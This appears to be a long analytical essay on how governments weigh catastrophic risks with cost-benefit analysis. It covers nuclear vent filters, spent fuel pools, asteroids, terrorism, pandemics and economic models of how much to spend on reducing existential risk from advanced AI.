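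*Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (Weitzman 2009) makes a similar argument. Nordhaus had objected that the standard formula for the value of consumption gives extreme results, but he used the same formula in his own climate model. Weitzman concluded that Nordhaus's results also depended on an arbitrary choice. The damage estimates depend on arbitrary choices too. Pindyck reports that in Nordhaus's model, 10°C of warming destroys 19 percent of consumption, far less than the 91 percent in Pindyck's example, and no one has observed an economy after that much warming.

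### When several catastrophes threaten

Agencies usually analyze one rule at a time, which works when each rule costs a tiny part of national income. Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that this approach can fail when projects are very large.

In their example, two catastrophes are certain to happen at a future date unless society prevents them. Each would cut consumption in half, so both together would leave a quarter. Preventing either costs 35 percent of consumption, both now and later. Society's welfare is minus the sum of 1 ÷ consumption at the two dates, so values closer to zero are better.

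| Choice | Consumption now | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent neither | 1.00 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| Prevent one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Prevent both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

Preventing either catastrophe while the other is still expected is worth up to 40 percent of consumption and costs 35 percent. An agency for each catastrophe would therefore recommend preventing it, but society does best by preventing only one. Preventing both is worth 60 percent of consumption rather than 80, because paying for the first project leaves people poorer and makes each further sacrifice hurt more. The second project is therefore worth only 33 percent of the consumption they have left.

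The threat of a second catastrophe can also strengthen the case for preventing the first. If the first were the only threat, preventing it would be worth 33 percent of consumption, so society should not pay 35 percent to do so. But the second catastrophe would leave people poor, which makes protecting what remains more valuable.

Martin and Pindyck describe an example with three catastrophes in which the best choice is to prevent the second and third but not the first, even though the first has by far the largest gap between benefit and cost. Officials who deal with the most serious threat first and then consider the others can therefore choose the wrong set. This result depends on very high prevention costs. In a case with two catastrophes, society should prevent both if preventing each costs 1 percent of consumption, so the result does not justify neglecting cheap precautions.

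### Choosing without probabilities

All these calculations use probabilities. Under Knightian uncertainty, officials can describe the possible outcomes but have no basis for saying how likely each one is. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, thinks that officials do face this problem, especially early in a pandemic or with a new technology, but that complete uncertainty is rare. Officials can often at least say that a risk is between 1 and 5 percent.

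Break-even analysis can sometimes settle a decision even when costs or benefits are uncertain. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, the benefits exceed the cost anywhere in that range. But if a technology's costs and benefits could each be anything from zero to $900 billion, the method can't show which is larger. Treating every outcome as equally likely doesn't help much, since officials have no more reason to believe that than any other assumption about the probabilities.

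The maximin rule avoids probabilities by comparing only the worst outcomes. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, whom Sunstein discusses, imagines a person choosing between a gamble in which she either gets $100 or is shot and one in which she gets either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Under maximin, she should choose the second, which seems sensible if she knows nothing about the odds. Gardiner took his conditions for using the rule from John Rawls, who thought it suited cases in which the odds are unknown, the chooser cares little about the extra gain, and the rejected option could have an unacceptable outcome. Gardiner added that the threat must be realistic.

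Real policies seldom meet the second condition, because precautions usually cost a lot. Sunstein describes three situations in which maximin goes wrong. In the first, removing the worst case is very expensive. A country that faces 20 possible catastrophes with unknown odds, and 20 serious hazards with odds of up to 90 percent, could spend everything on the first catastrophe and have nothing left for the likely harms. In the second, removing the worst case means giving up large benefits. If a new technology might bring $2 billion a year or lose $10 million, following maximin would mean banning it to avoid a minor loss. In the third, the precaution creates new risks. For example, missile defenses might make a nuclear war less deadly, or they might provoke one.

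Sunstein would follow maximin when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, the possible gains are similar, and little is lost by being careful. This is a rough cost-benefit analysis without probabilities. He accepts that this approach will sometimes lead to too many precautions. Such judgments also call for caution because earlier writers applied maximin to nuclear power and genetically modified crops, examples that Sunstein thinks now look badly out of date.

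Some economists deny that Knightian uncertainty exists, arguing that people's choices reveal the odds they have in mind. Phillips-Robins applies this argument to officials, for whom doing nothing is also a choice. Suppose a government refuses to spend $1 billion on a precaution against a $1 trillion loss. If it weighs costs against expected benefits, it has acted as if the precaution lowers the chance of the loss by less than one in a thousand.

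Sunstein replies that such a number describes the choice and is not evidence about the world. A political scientist could give odds on whether Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody should act on them. The one-in-a-thousand threshold doesn't measure how likely the loss is, but it gives experts a narrower question to argue about.

### Numbers with written reasons

Phillips-Robins proposed that Circular A-4 tell agencies to both quantify the costs and benefits of policies on catastrophic risks and justify the policies in words. He rejected the precautionary principle, which critics of cost-benefit analysis offer as an alternative, partly because it never treats a risk as small enough to accept. Suppose a heart drug would save thousands of lives, but there is a 0.001 percent chance that trials missed a side effect that would harm millions. A rule that forbids any chance of the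 worst case would ban the drug.

He also shares Sunstein's objection that precautions can create new dangers, since a ban on research into dangerous viruses might prevent the next pandemic or leave the world unprepared for it. Even when a precaution would clearly reduce the risk, officials still have to decide which precautions to buy and how much to spend, because no policy eliminates the danger of a pandemic. Defenders of the precautionary principle often respond by applying it only to threats above some level of plausibility. Phillips-Robins answers that setting the level requires an estimate of probability, and that an agency with such an estimate might as well use it in a cost-benefit analysis.

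He wants written reasons because the numbers are unreliable when tails are fat. Having to explain a decision should make officials think harder, consult outside experts and expose their reasoning to Congress and the public. This is sensible, but a written case can bring back the errors the calculation was meant to correct. A vivid scenario is easier to describe than a dull one, and people who rely on the availability heuristic will judge it more likely. The explanation is more useful if it describes how the disaster would happen, what evidence supports each step and how the policy would interrupt it.

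### Tiny probabilities of huge losses

If a loss is large enough, multiplying it by almost any probability gives a large number. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner put the cost of human extinction at no less than $600 trillion. At that value, reducing the chance of extinction by one in a million is worth $600 million. If the true reduction is one in a billion, it is worth $600,000. Hardly anyone can use evidence to tell these two probabilities apart, yet the difference could decide whether a program gets funded.

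Posner discussed a suggestion that particle accelerators might create a strange form of matter that would collapse the Earth. The chance was extremely small, but if extinction is bad enough, even that chance could justify banning the accelerators. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, because a stranger could demand someone's wallet by promising an unimaginable reward and pointing out that the promise might be true.

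Ignoring every probability below some cutoff would stop the mugger, but any cutoff is arbitrary. It is also hard to say where the reasoning goes wrong. Saving a million lives with a probability of 99.999 percent is better than saving one life for certain. Trading a slightly lower probability for vastly more lives saved also seems better, and so does making the same kind of trade again. After enough trades, the probability is close to zero. Someone who rejects the final gamble has to reject one of the trades that led to it.

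Phillips-Robins thinks the best answer is that extraordinary claims deserve less belief. Suppose a program's supporters claim it will save ten lives, and an official thinks there is an even chance they are right. The program's expected benefit is then five lives. If another program's supporters claim it will save ten billion lives, and she gives them a one in 100 billion chance of being right, its expected benefit is a tenth of a life. The second program has a lower expected benefit because the probability she assigns to the claim is smaller by a greater factor than the claimed benefit is larger.

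This works against a stranger's story, but it doesn't justify dismissing a threat with a known physical cause, such as an asteroid or a virus. An official determined to do nothing could also use it to dismiss any large danger. Weitzman warned against treating a small, imprecise probability as zero.

### Finding the assumption that matters

*Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) estimates the benefit of halving all human-caused risks of global catastrophe. It finds substantial benefits, but the main version of its model uses a discount rate of zero and counts people over a period on the scale of a million years. At that rate, even a small yearly benefit adds up to a huge sum over the period, so someone who rejects a zero rate has no reason to accept the main estimate. The estimated benefits are smaller at positive rates.

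Nordhaus suggests a similar check for rare events. Suppose a city considers only earthquakes with at least a 1 percent chance each year and bans building within 100 meters of a fault. It can repeat the analysis including earthquakes with a 0.1 percent chance, then 0.01 percent, and so on. If the distance stays near 100 meters, the city can ignore the rarest earthquakes. If it grows to 200 meters, then 400, then 1,000, the decision depends on earthquakes that nobody has recorded, and better data on ordinary ones will not settle it.

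## How governments have weighed nuclear, asteroid, terrorist and pandemic risks

In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three of its reactors melted down. The United States had 31 reactors of similar design. When the core of such a reactor melts, pressure builds in the containment, the structure meant to hold radioactive material inside, and operators may have to open a vent to keep it from bursting. In 2012 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered plants to install reliable vents. It then had to decide whether the vents should be strong enough to work after a meltdown, and whether to add filters that would catch most of the radioactive material.

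### Filters on reactor vents

If the NRC finds that a change is necessary for "adequate protection" of the public, it cannot consider costs. Otherwise, the change must make the public substantially safer, and the improvement must justify the cost. NRC staff used this second test in their 2012 *Evaluation of Options*.

They estimated that each reactor would have an accident of the relevant kind about once in 50,000 years, or about one every 1,600 years among the 31. They then valued the harm a filter would prevent. For example, it would reduce the expected radiation dose, added up over everyone within 50 miles, by 8.2 rem a year. At $2,000 per rem, that is worth $16,400 a year. Over the 25 years left on an average reactor's license, discounted at 3 percent, it comes to about $290,000.

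| Thousands of dollars per reactor | Stronger vent | Stronger vent with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Radiation doses to the public avoided | 150 | 290 |
| Radiation doses to workers avoided | 11 | 19 |
| Damage outside the plant avoided | 348 | 600 |
| Damage at the plant avoided | 268 | 430 |
| **Total benefits** | 777 | 1,339 |
| **Total costs** | 2,027 | 16,127 |

Neither option passed the cost-benefit test. The stronger vent would break even if each reactor had an accident about once in 19,000 years, and the filtered vent if each had one about once in 4,200 years. When the staff assumed that accidents were ten times as likely, the stronger vent passed easily, but the filtered one still fell $2.7 million short. The filtered vent passed only when they also doubled the value of avoiding a rem of radiation exposure, and then by $353,000.

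Even that result overstates the filter's value, because it compares a filtered vent with no change. Once a plant has the stronger vent, adding the filter costs another $14.1 million and brings $562,000 in extra benefits, or about $7 million with both of the more favorable assumptions.

The size of the accident mattered more than these comparisons suggest. In one of the staff's main scenarios, the accident contaminated 72 square kilometers and caused $850 million of damage outside the plant. In a pessimistic simulation, the plant's water pool and sprays removed little of the radioactive material before it escaped, and the damage was $33 billion. Preventing that damage would be worth $11.6 million per reactor at the original accident rate. Preventing the radiation doses would add $2.8 million, or $5.6 million at the higher value per rem. The filter's benefits would then be $14 million to $17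 million, close to its cost. This assumes that every accident goes as badly as the pessimistic simulation. Some commenters on the analysis also thought a filter would cost two or three times what the staff estimated.

The staff recommended filters anyway. They argued that the odds and the damage were uncertain, that this type of containment would probably fail if the core melted, and that most other countries with such reactors had installed filters or planned to. Phillips-Robins later asked for written reasons like these alongside the numbers. But the staff could not say how much each reason was worth, so an official could accept all of them and still think $16 million per reactor was too much.

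In March 2013, the NRC announced that it would require the stronger vents and gave its staff a year to study filters and ways to achieve similar results with existing equipment. National Geographic's *U.S. Nuclear Regulators Defer Decision on Vent Filters* (2013) reported that the vote to postpone the filters was 3–2. The industry had argued that there were better ways to avoid a release, according to a New York Times article quoted by SEJ (2013). Allison Macfarlane, who chaired the commission, voted for the filters and said that traveling through deserted villages near Fukushima had influenced her. The villages were evidence of a real harm from nuclear accidents, though their influence on her could also be called an example of the availability heuristic. In August 2015, the commission voted 3–1 against asking for public comment on the question, according to the office of Senator Markey (2015),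 who wanted the filters.

The commissioners required the stronger vents even though the costs were 2.6 times the measured benefits, so they did not use the cost-benefit total as a strict cutoff. They refused to require filtered vents, whose costs were 12 times the measured benefits.

### Used fuel in crowded pools

Nuclear fuel stays hot and radioactive after use, so operators keep it in pools of water. American plants pack these pools densely. If a pool lost its water, the fuel could catch fire, and a fuller pool could release more radioactive material. After the Fukushima accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission considered making plants move older fuel into dry casks sooner.

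The agency's staff concluded that severe earthquakes did not endanger the pools and that moving the fuel sooner would not make the public substantially safer. Slides from NRC (2014) describe the analysis as conservative, meaning that its assumptions increased the calculated benefits of moving the fuel. In May 2014 the commissioners voted 4–1 against requiring the earlier move. The majority thought the small gain in safety did not justify the extreme cost, and one stated reason was that regulation should rest on the best available research (Dillon (2014), in *NRC Decides Against Expedited Transfer of SNF to Dry Casks*). The commission also told its staff to stop general studies of the question (Bavol (2014), in *Staff Requirements*), with only Macfarlane voting to continue them.

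Lyman, Schoeppner and von Hippel (2017), in *Nuclear safety regulation in the post-Fukushima era*, argue that the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's screening process did not adequately account for the contamination of large areas of land. They believe a fire in a densely packed spent fuel pool could be a much greater catastrophe than Fukushima. They want the agency to use more realistic numbers and also consider the effects on society.

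A method focused on health can miss such losses, as the vent analysis shows. If people evacuate in time, even a very large radioactive release may kill few of them. A measure that mainly prevents a region from being abandoned may therefore seem to add little to public health and safety, and can fail the first part of the test before anyone compares costs and benefits. The staff's main vent analysis also left out radiation doses more than 50 miles away and the shutdown of distant reactors, as happened in Japan after Fukushima.

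The staff could answer that their pessimistic assumptions about the pools more than made up for any omissions. That may be true, but nobody can tell without estimating both the harm they overstated and the harm they left out.

### Asteroids and the odds implied by a budget

In the early 2000s NASA was searching for asteroids at least a kilometer wide, which could do damage worldwide. In 2003 a team of scientists working for the agency weighed the costs and benefits of looking for smaller ones. They estimated the average yearly harm from impacts and how much of it different telescopes could prevent by giving early warning. The team recommended finding 90 percent of potentially dangerous asteroids at least 140 meters wide, and estimated that suitable systems would cost roughly $240 million to $400 million, far less than the benefits. In 2005 Congress adopted a similar target with a deadline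 of 2020, which NASA missed.

Cost-benefit analysis suits asteroids unusually well because craters and telescope surveys show roughly how often impacts of each size occur. The analysis gave Congress a specific target for addressing a danger that had not killed anyone in living memory, but NASA still needed money to meet the target.

Richard Posner suggested a way to judge such budgets in his book *Catastrophe* (2004). Instead of estimating a probability and deriving the right amount to spend, his inverse method starts with what the government spends:

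implied yearly probability = yearly spending ÷ loss if the disaster happens.

NASA was spending about $4 million a year on finding asteroids at the time. Dividing that by $600 trillion, Posner's minimum value for human extinction, gives a yearly probability of about one in 150 million. If scientists think extinction is much more likely than that, the government is probably spending too little. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* puts the yearly chance of an asteroid or comet causing extinction at between one in 100 million and one in a billion, so by this test NASA's budget was about right.

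But the formula assumes that the money removes the whole risk. If $4 million a year removed only a tenth of the risk, the implied probability would be one in 15 million. The example also leaves out smaller asteroids, which hit the Earth far more often. And a government may spend nothing on a danger because nothing would help, as with a nearby exploding star, rather than because it thinks the danger is unlikely.

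The value assigned to the loss matters just as much. In 2007 Jason Matheny calculated that halving the risk of extinction from asteroids this century would be worth far more than it would cost. He counted the lives of future generations without discounting them, which makes extinction a much larger loss than $600 trillion.

### Terrorism and pandemics

Governments can also spend too much on a rare danger. In 2011 the political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart analyzed American spending on domestic security, which had risen by about $75 billion a year after the attacks of September 11, 2001. They assumed the extra spending prevented 45 percent of the losses terrorists would otherwise cause. It would then break even only if terrorists would otherwise cause $167 billion in losses a year, equivalent to 1,667 attacks doing $100 million of damage each, or more than four a day.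 They chose $100 million as roughly the damage a failed car bomb in New York's Times Square in 2010 might have done.

Mueller and Stewart concluded that the United States spent too much on homeland security after the September 11 attacks. That fits Sunstein's account of probability neglect, in which people pay little attention to how likely a harm is when they can picture it vividly. Politicians may also have feared being blamed for a second attack more than being blamed for waste.

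The threat of small attacks almost certainly can't justify the spending, but the threat of very large ones might, because an attack that did $5 trillion of damage once every 30 years would also average $167 billion a year. Mueller and Stewart's critics therefore have to argue that terrorists could plausibly destroy much of a city with a nuclear weapon, and that the extra spending makes this much less likely. Airport searches do little to prevent a nuclear attack, so a break-even analysis is more useful for each program than for total spending.

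US officials had good estimates of the harm a pandemic could do, but did too little to prepare. In September 2019 the White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated that an influenza pandemic could cost the United States between $413 billion and $3.8 trillion, and that the worst case would kill more than half a million Americans. It recommended investing in faster ways to make vaccines. Covid-19 appeared about three months later. By then, the main federal grant for helping states prepare for health emergencies had fallen from over $900 million a year in the early 2000s to under $700 million.

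Livermore (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk Review*, adds that experts had long expected a severe pandemic, and that earlier outbreaks had shown that coronaviruses in particular were a threat. He thinks the United States prepared badly partly because no single agency was clearly responsible. Different agencies handled monitoring, vaccines and medical supplies, while states and cities made many of the decisions.

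### Risks that nobody proposes to regulate

Livermore, a law professor, argues that the main obstacle to using cost-benefit analysis on catastrophic risks is procedural. OIRA can improve or stop a rule an agency proposes, but it does not review an agency's decision to do nothing. If no agency proposes a rule on engineered viruses, nobody has to calculate what such a rule would be worth.

The courts give agencies another reason not to act. An agency that issues a rule has to collect data, answer public comments and defend the rule against lawsuits, and it can avoid most of this by doing nothing. People can petition for a rule, but judges rarely overturn an agency's refusal. Judges also don't strike down rules on the grounds that the agency could have done more good by working on something else.

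Some economists would reply that agencies want larger budgets and more power, so they will find every problem worth regulating on their own and only need someone to restrain them. Livermore considers this a caricature. Agency heads do not earn more when their agency's budget grows, and new rules bring controversy. Some officials want their agency to do less.

He expects agencies to neglect catastrophic risks more than ordinary ones. Nobody is clearly responsible for many of these risks, including those from advanced AI. Most of the people in danger live abroad or are not yet born, so they cannot vote. The risks also look tiny within a politician's career. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of a disaster adds up to about 5 percent over 50,000 years, but only four in a million over a presidential term.

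Livermore proposes that the president order a Catastrophic Risk Review. Each agency would send a working group led by OIRA a plan for finding such risks within its area. Within 300 days, and after public comment, the group would recommend new rules, laws or research funding that pass a cost-benefit test. Once the backlog was dealt with, the review would become routine. This resembles the search for neglected risks that Kuran and Sunstein proposed in 1999.

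OIRA has done similar work before. Under President George W. Bush, it sent agencies a dozen "prompt letters" suggesting action, including the one on trans fats that Sunstein used as a counterexample. Under President Obama, agencies reviewed their old rules and found several hundred possible changes, worth billions of dollars. Livermore admits that nobody knows whether these efforts were the best use of the agencies' time. The Obama review covered rules agencies already had, which are easier to assess than dangers they have never dealt with. Livermore warns that OIRA has too few staff to take on the work without more money.

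His diagnosis fits pandemics better than nuclear power. The NRC analyzed both filters and spent fuel in detail, and the dispute was over how much damage an accident would do, how likely one was, and what to count. But an accident abroad had put both issues on its agenda, which supports his view that something other than cost-benefit analysis usually decides what agencies examine. The 2019 influenza study is harder for him to explain, because the White House had already done the kind of analysis he wants. A review would have to lead to a budget request or a proposed rule to achieve more than that study did.

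Livermore also believes that many precautions against catastrophes would pass a cost-benefit test with current methods, but he gives no calculation. The NRC's filters failed such a test, so some precautions that supporters of his review expect it to justify might fail too.

LawAI, the research group that published his proposal, suggested a smaller change in its comments on the 2023 draft of Circular A-4. It wanted OIRA to treat any rule that might raise or lower the risk of a catastrophe as significant, even if the rule was otherwise too minor for a full analysis. This would cover a cheap rule with a dangerous side effect, but an agency would still have to propose the rule first.

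## Calculations of how much to spend on the risks of advanced AI

Economists have begun to do the kind of calculation for advanced AI that Posner and Matheny did for asteroids. Many AI researchers think that future systems could help someone design a deadly virus, or could escape human control and kill nearly everyone. No such disaster has happened, so analysts cannot estimate its probability from past events, as they can for asteroid impacts by counting craters. In their models, the best level of spending ranges from nothing to more than a quarter of a country's income every year.

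### From Covid-19 to a share of national income

The economist Charles Jones (2025) begins *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* with the American response to Covid-19. The disease posed a risk of death of about 0.3 percent, and Americans cut back economic activity so much that the country lost nearly 4 percent of its GDP. Many experts think the risk of an AI catastrophe over the next decade is at least as large, so Jones suggests that a similar sacrifice could be worthwhile.

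He doesn't rely heavily on this comparison, since there is little reason to think 4 percent was the right amount. People in 2020 could see hospitals filling up, so their reaction is also weak evidence of what they would pay to avoid a danger that nobody has experienced.

Jones's main argument uses the value of a statistical life. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than US GDP per person of about $85,000. The money would protect decades of remaining life, so people could spread the payment over the years before the disaster. That suggests spending 5 to 10 percent of income a year, before accounting for how well the spending works.

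He makes that allowance with a formula:

s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life,

where s is the share of income to spend. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The value of life is in years of consumption. The average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so $10 million is about 180 years' worth.

Jones then applies the formula to numbers he considers low, an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1 percent. The result is 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, so he concludes that spending at least 1.8 percent of GDP could be justified. At that effectiveness, doubling the budget would reduce a 1 percent risk only to about 0.993 percent.

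### The full model

In Jones's full model, each extra dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before. His baseline has a 1 percent risk of extinction ten years from now, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending one year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The baseline counts only people alive today, and its best budget is 15.8 percent of GDP every year. The table shows how the best budget changes when he changes one assumption at a time.

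| Assumption | Best yearly spending (share of GDP) | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A statistical life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| Future people count, as many as are alive now | 29.5% | 0.56% |

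Jones also ran 10 million simulations with random combinations of assumptions, including a risk between 0 and 2 percent. The best budget averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent. When he let the risk go as high as 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent of GDP and the share of runs with no spending fell to 13 percent. Jones chose the ranges himself with little evidence, so these shares are not probabilities that spending is worthwhile.

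Summaries often confuse the 8.1 percent average with the 15.8 percent baseline. Jones's own conclusion attaches "more than 8%" to the baseline assumptions.

### When the best budget is zero

In the model, the best budget is zero if

effectiveness × years × willingness to pay < 1.

Effectiveness is the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would remove. The baseline value is 0.5. Willingness to pay is what people would give to remove all of that risk, as a share of one year's GDP. Jones puts it at 0.6. With ten years to spend the money, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If spending were only a fifth as effective, the product would fall to 0.6 and the government should spend nothing. It should also spend nothing if effectiveness stayed at the baseline but the risk were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, because the product would then be 0.3.

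The baseline budget is hard to reconcile with the value of life used to calculate it. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years adds up to 1.58 years of GDP, or about $134,000 per American, and lowers each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point. That is about $40 million for each death avoided, four times the value Jones started with. The total spending is also far more than the 0.6 years of GDP he calculates people would pay to remove all the removable risk.

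The cause seems to be that the March 2025 draft counts ten years of sacrifice as if they were one. The formula behind the 1.8 percent has the same problem when the spending lasts a decade. Removing the ten years from the condition for zero spending makes the product 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and on the baseline assumptions the government should then spend nothing. The simulation average would also fall.

This doesn't show that spending on AI safety is a waste. Jones's baseline assumes that spending a year of American GDP, about $29 trillion, would reduce the risk by only a quarter of a percentage point. Each dollar might reduce the risk by much more than that implies, especially in the first few billion.

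### A cheaper package of precautions

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley consider disasters that would kill at least 5 billion people. They take most of their probabilities from the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the chance over the next century at 10 percent for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3 percent for one from engineered pandemics and 5 percent for a full-scale nuclear war. The chance of at least one of these is about 17 percent per century, or 1.85 percent per decade. An American's chance of dying in such a disaster in the next ten years would then be about 1 percent, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

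"How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?", by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, proposes a package of precautions that would cost the US government less than $400 billion over a decade. Shulman and Thornley think it would lower the risk of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the population, so the package would save 181,500 American lives on average. They value each life at $7 million, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, and assume that the government pays the full cost now but the benefit comes only after ten years. Even at a discount rate of 7 percent, the benefit is $646 billion. About $517 billion of that goes to Americans already alive, so the package passes a cost-benefit test even if future generations are given no value.

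Shulman and Thornley consider these assumptions too cautious. If the package lowered the risk by 0.5 percentage points, which they think more likely, its benefits would be over five times its costs. If the calculation also used the department's main value of life and a 3 percent discount rate, the benefits would be over 20 times the costs.

Shulman and Thornley have a political reason for leaving out future generations. If preventing future people from existing is an overwhelming loss, governments should accept extreme sacrifices now for tiny reductions in the risk of extinction, and voters would vote out any government that tried. A policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would ask people to pay little more than the protection is worth to them. Shulman and Thornley expect it to reduce the risk of extinction by almost as much as a policy that counted future generations.

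Of the roughly $320 billion in itemized costs, about $300 billion is for pandemics and at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. The pandemic measures also have the best evidence. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, more than those measures cost. An official can accept that argument without believing any forecast about AI. But because pandemic measures make up most of the package, the whole could pass a cost-benefit test that the AI part would fail on its own.

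The two calculations differ most in how much they assume spending reduces the risk. In Jones's baseline, $400 billion would lower the risk by about 0.005 percentage points, a twentieth of the effect Shulman and Thornley assume. If they are right, and the same would be true of money spent only on AI, Jones's other baseline assumptions would justify spending about 1.4 percent of GDP a year, even with all ten years of sacrifice counted. His conclusion that the country should spend at least 1 percent could therefore hold, but only if spending reduces the risk far more than he assumes in his baseline.

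Neither paper has data on how likely the spending is to prevent a catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit what we know about ours, and find it plausible that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. On their cautious figures, the package would cover its cost if it did so in about one in 1,600. Their estimate may well be right, but it is an intuitive judgment about a very small probability, and people are known to be bad at judging those.

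### Accidents short of extinction

Most AI accidents would do much less damage. In October 2025 Brian Jackson and David Frelinger of RAND, a research organization, published a study of how to value precautions against AI disasters, from industrial accidents to extinction. According to *September 11 2001 Terrorist Attacks*, a RAND web page that lists the study, they examine what must be true for different kinds of prevention, mitigation and response to be worth their cost. This is the question a break-even analysis answers. Their scenarios draw on past cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters, with costs from millions of dollars to billions or more (Jackson 2026, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*).

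Suppose a precaution costs $100 million a year and halves the chance of an accident. If the accident would do $10 billion of damage, the precaution breaks even when the accident has a 2 percent chance of happening each year. If it would do $1 trillion of damage, a chance of one in 5,000 a year is enough. Companies and insurers may soon see enough incidents to estimate the chance of a $10 billion accident, but they will probably never see enough to estimate the chance of a $1 trillion one.

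Jackson expects damaging accidents to become a normal part of using AI. He therefore argues that a country should judge its AI strategy by the benefits minus the damage. A country that adopted advanced AI later but handled accidents better could end up ahead of the one that adopted it first. If so, some precautions would be worth their cost even to governments that don't believe AI could cause human extinction.

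### When the same tools favor taking the risk

Jones assumes in his 2025 paper that companies will develop advanced AI whatever governments do. In a 2024 paper, he asked what chance of extinction from AI people should accept if it raised economic growth to 10 percent a year. He found that relatively large risks can be worth taking if AI also lowers death rates.

Discounting usually weakens the case for precautions, but it can strengthen the case for precautions against AI. Suppose, to simplify, that a 40-year-old woman expects to live another 40 years, and that AI will either kill her immediately or add 10 years to the end of her life. If she values every year equally, she should accept any risk of death below 20 percent. The limit falls to 13 percent at a discount rate of 2 percent, and to about 3 percent at a rate of 7 percent, because the danger is immediate and the extra years are four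 decades away.

The example leaves out everyone who would live after her. Extinction would prevent them from ever living, and they would gain nothing from her extra ten years, so someone who cares about future people should accept only a much smaller risk.

Governments might also be able to delay advanced AI. About 0.9 percent of Americans die each year. If AI would prevent all of those deaths once it arrived, a one-year delay would save lives on balance only if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.9 percentage points. If AI would prevent a tenth of them, the threshold would be 0.09 percentage points. Both thresholds count only the deaths of people alive today.

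Other economists have reached conflicting conclusions with similar models. Jones cites Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who find that it can be best to delay a technology whose damage is irreversible. He also cites Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell, who suggest that faster growth could be safer because it would get humanity through a dangerous period sooner. In some versions of a model by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, people would rather never develop advanced AI.

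### Probabilities without a record

All of these results depend on the probability of catastrophe. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median answer for the chance of extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment was 5 or 10 percent, depending on how the question was worded. Between 41 and 51 percent put the chance above 10 percent. The economist and Australian minister Andrew Leigh reported these figures in a May 2026 lecture, *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026).

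The survey questions were about the long run, so the answers can't be used directly in a model of the next ten years. Expertise in building AI also may not make someone good at forecasting disasters. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that in an earlier survey, small changes in wording changed researchers' answers by an implausible amount. Frederick found the same problem when he asked the public about future lives.

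Another approach is to look for comparable past events. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas-Groff (2023) collected sets of events that an AI takeover might resemble and used them to estimate a starting probability. He had to make many decisions about which events to include and how to combine them, and he did not recommend treating the result as conclusive.

Growiec and Prettner collected risk estimates from researchers and people in the industry that range from zero to 20 percent or more. In Jones's model, a risk of 0.1 percent is too low to justify any spending. Anyone who wants a particular budget can therefore find an expert whose estimate supports it.

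Jones replied to such doubts in an article by Stanford GSB (2026). He said that even a 1 percent probability justifies large measures, so people don't have to believe it is 90 percent before they act. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that only pessimists should pay for safety, but it doesn't help someone who sees no more reason to believe in 1 percent than in 0.01 percent.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should make reducing uncertainty a policy goal in its own right and prepare society to withstand many kinds of harm. They warn that drastic measures against an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to resemble earlier technologies. Jones's model excludes this possibility, because in it more spending always lowers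 the risk. Even a very high estimate of the danger can't justify a measure that would raise the risk.

### Disasters nobody has thought of

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that officials can't name the possible outcomes of advanced AI, as they could under Knightian uncertainty. Regulators assessing a new drug already know what harms such as liver damage or cancer look like and how to count them. Analysts who list the ways AI could cause a disaster will leave out the ones they haven't imagined, so their estimate of the total harm will be too low.

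Carpenter and colleagues want one group to write detailed stories of possible disasters and a separate group of insurance underwriters to estimate how likely each disaster is and how much damage it would do. The US government already asks insurers to do the underwriters' part for terrorism. In one exercise, insurers received the street corner, amount of explosive and wind direction for an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive cesium over Atlanta, and had to estimate their losses.

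Carpenter and colleagues expect the process to reduce excessive fear as well as complacency, since some frightening ideas prove implausible when someone has to explain how they would happen. Separating the writers from the underwriters should limit the influence of a vivid story, but the underwriters will still have read the story just before they estimate its probability.

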